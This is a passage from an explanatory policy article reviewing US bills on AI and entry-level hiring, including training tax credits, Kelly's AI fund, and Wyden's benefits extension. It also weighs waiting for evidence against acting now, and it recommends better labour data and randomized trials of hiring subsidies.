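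The bills in Congress mostly avoid this problem by paying for other things, such as AI training. The AI Workforce Training Act would give firms a credit for 30% of the cost of teaching employees to use AI, up to $2,500 per worker a year, MeriTalk reports. A firm would have to spend about $8,300 on a worker to collect the full credit. The credit applies to any employee, so a firm could use it only for experienced staff and continue to hire fewer beginners.

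Congress.wiki's *American Workforce Act* describes a bill that comes closer to a hiring subsidy. It would pay employers to provide salaried training positions, with bonuses for hiring, but only for people without a bachelor's degree. It could help a young receptionist or customer service worker, and the Stanford economists did find a gap among jobs that don't require a degree. It would not help an accounting graduate. In June, Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed tax credits for both training and hiring, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New bill would reward companies for training and hiring the human workforce* (2026). PolicyRisk's *LEARN AI Act* outlines a House bill that would encourage AI instruction in apprenticeships without funding more places.

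The most ambitious bill came six weeks after the revision, on 24 September, when Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act. It would tax digital advertising, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI firms. The money would go into a fund that starts with $30 billion from the Treasury, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). Part of the fund would help people move from paid service into jobs that depend on judgment, physical presence and relationships. Kelly had published a plan in the autumn of 2025, so the revision didn't prompt the idea.

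Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, says national service jobs could give "entry level workers being squeezed out by AI" experience and judgment. His comment appears in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a collection of endorsements from the Office of Senator Mark Kelly. National service might be the most useful proposal for a graduate with no job, though a year of public service may not persuade a bank to hire a trainee accountant.

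Kelly's program could also widen the headline gap between exposed and less exposed jobs. If it raised early-career employment in less exposed jobs from 110% to 115% of its November 2022 level and left exposed jobs at 89%, the gap would grow from 19% to 23%, although more young people would be in work. A government that judged its policies by the gap would consider the program a failure.

Kelly's bill would also raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of previous wages for 26 weeks. In October, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon proposed doubling the duration of benefits to 52 weeks if unemployment jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Benefits depend on past earnings, so neither change would help someone who has never been hired.

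| Bill | Before or after the revision | Last known status | What it offers a graduate nobody has hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Before (November 2025) | In Senate committee, June 2026 | A partial count of unfilled posts |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Before | Introduced | Job forecasts |
| Workforce Transparency Act | Before (April 2026) | In Senate committee | Better data on AI use |
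| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Before | Awaiting signature, late August 2026 | Employers' reports |
| AI Workforce Training Act | Before | Introduced | Nothing directly |
| American Workforce Act | Before (October 2025) | No progress since introduction | Nothing, since it excludes graduates |
| Liccardo's tax credits | Before (June 2026) | Proposed | Possibly a subsidized job |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | After (September 2026) | Introduced, no co-sponsors | Paid service work |
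| Wyden's benefits bill | After (October 2026) | Introduced | Nothing without earlier earnings |

None of the bills in the table is known to cite the study. Federal AI legislation has moved slowly in general. As of 3 August, the *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list kept by the law firm Steptoe, included only one enacted law, which concerns intimate images.

### The case for waiting

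Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, told senators that weaker job entry among people aged 22 to 25 was the clearest sign of possible trouble. But Palagashvili argued that the evidence doesn't yet establish AI as the main cause, partly because hiring in many occupations exposed to AI began falling before ChatGPT came out.

A policy aimed at the wrong cause of the decline in entry-level hiring can waste a lot of money. If firms are hiring less because of interest rates or general caution, hiring will recover when conditions improve, and a subsidy that arrives at the same time will mostly pay for hires that firms would have made anyway. If remote work is the cause, better supervision of beginners would help more than a tax on software.

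Rinehart suggested in testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee that AI could affect entry-level hiring without replacing workers. AI has changed how people look for jobs, which may make it harder for employers to identify good candidates who have no track record. If so, taxing automation would not address the problem. Work trials or trusted certificates might help more, because they would show employers what an applicant can do.

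Waiting for proof also carries a risk, because help may come too late for people who are 22 to 25 now. Korinek made the point more generally when the July statement came out, saying that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late."

GovAI says that overreacting could misdirect money and underpreparing could leave workers without support. SIEPR, whose July brief cites the Stanford study, says the right policy depends on how quickly the change happens, because a change over three years is a different problem from one over twenty. Its researchers recommend preparing possible responses while the evidence comes in. That seems the better course for taxes on AI and large hiring subsidies, which would be expensive and hard to withdraw.

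### Measures that make sense whatever the cause

Proposals for better data are the easiest to justify. Senator Mark Kelly and two Indiana Republicans, Jim Banks and Todd Young, have introduced a bill to modernize federal labor surveys (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *Kelly, Banks, Young Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track, Inform AI’s Impact*). At a Senate hearing in July, Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center asked for common definitions so that different surveys measure the same thing. Palagashvili recommended linking firms' survey answers to their actual hiring and wages, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026).

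The Census Bureau already asks firms whether they use AI. Linking their answers to monthly hires by age and occupation would be more useful than another count of layoffs. Researchers could then compare firms that use AI with similar firms that don't, without relying on managers to guess why a position went unfilled. The comparison wouldn't prove that AI caused any difference in hiring, but it would fill the largest gap in the payroll data.

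Helping firms train beginners can also be justified without reference to AI, because trained staff can leave for rivals. In the earlier invented example, where a firm lost $10,000 on each trainee, a subsidy slightly above that amount would make training worthwhile. The same subsidy would work if remote supervision had made trainees more expensive. It would do much less during a general slump, when firms have no work to give trainees.

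Congress could also write a plan now that takes effect only when conditions worsen, in line with GovAI's call for policies that governments can adjust and scale. Wyden's bill works this way, but its trigger is unemployment, which has risen little among recent graduates even as firms hired fewer beginners into jobs exposed to AI. A trigger based on the hiring rate of people under 26 would respond sooner. It should use several months of data from more than one source, because the Stanford economists' estimates changed when they cleaned up their occupation codes.

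Any hiring subsidy should start as a trial. If a state offered it to randomly chosen firms in the first year and to the rest in the second, researchers could measure how many more junior workers the first group hired in the first year. The state would then know whether each additional job cost it $5,000 or $55,000.
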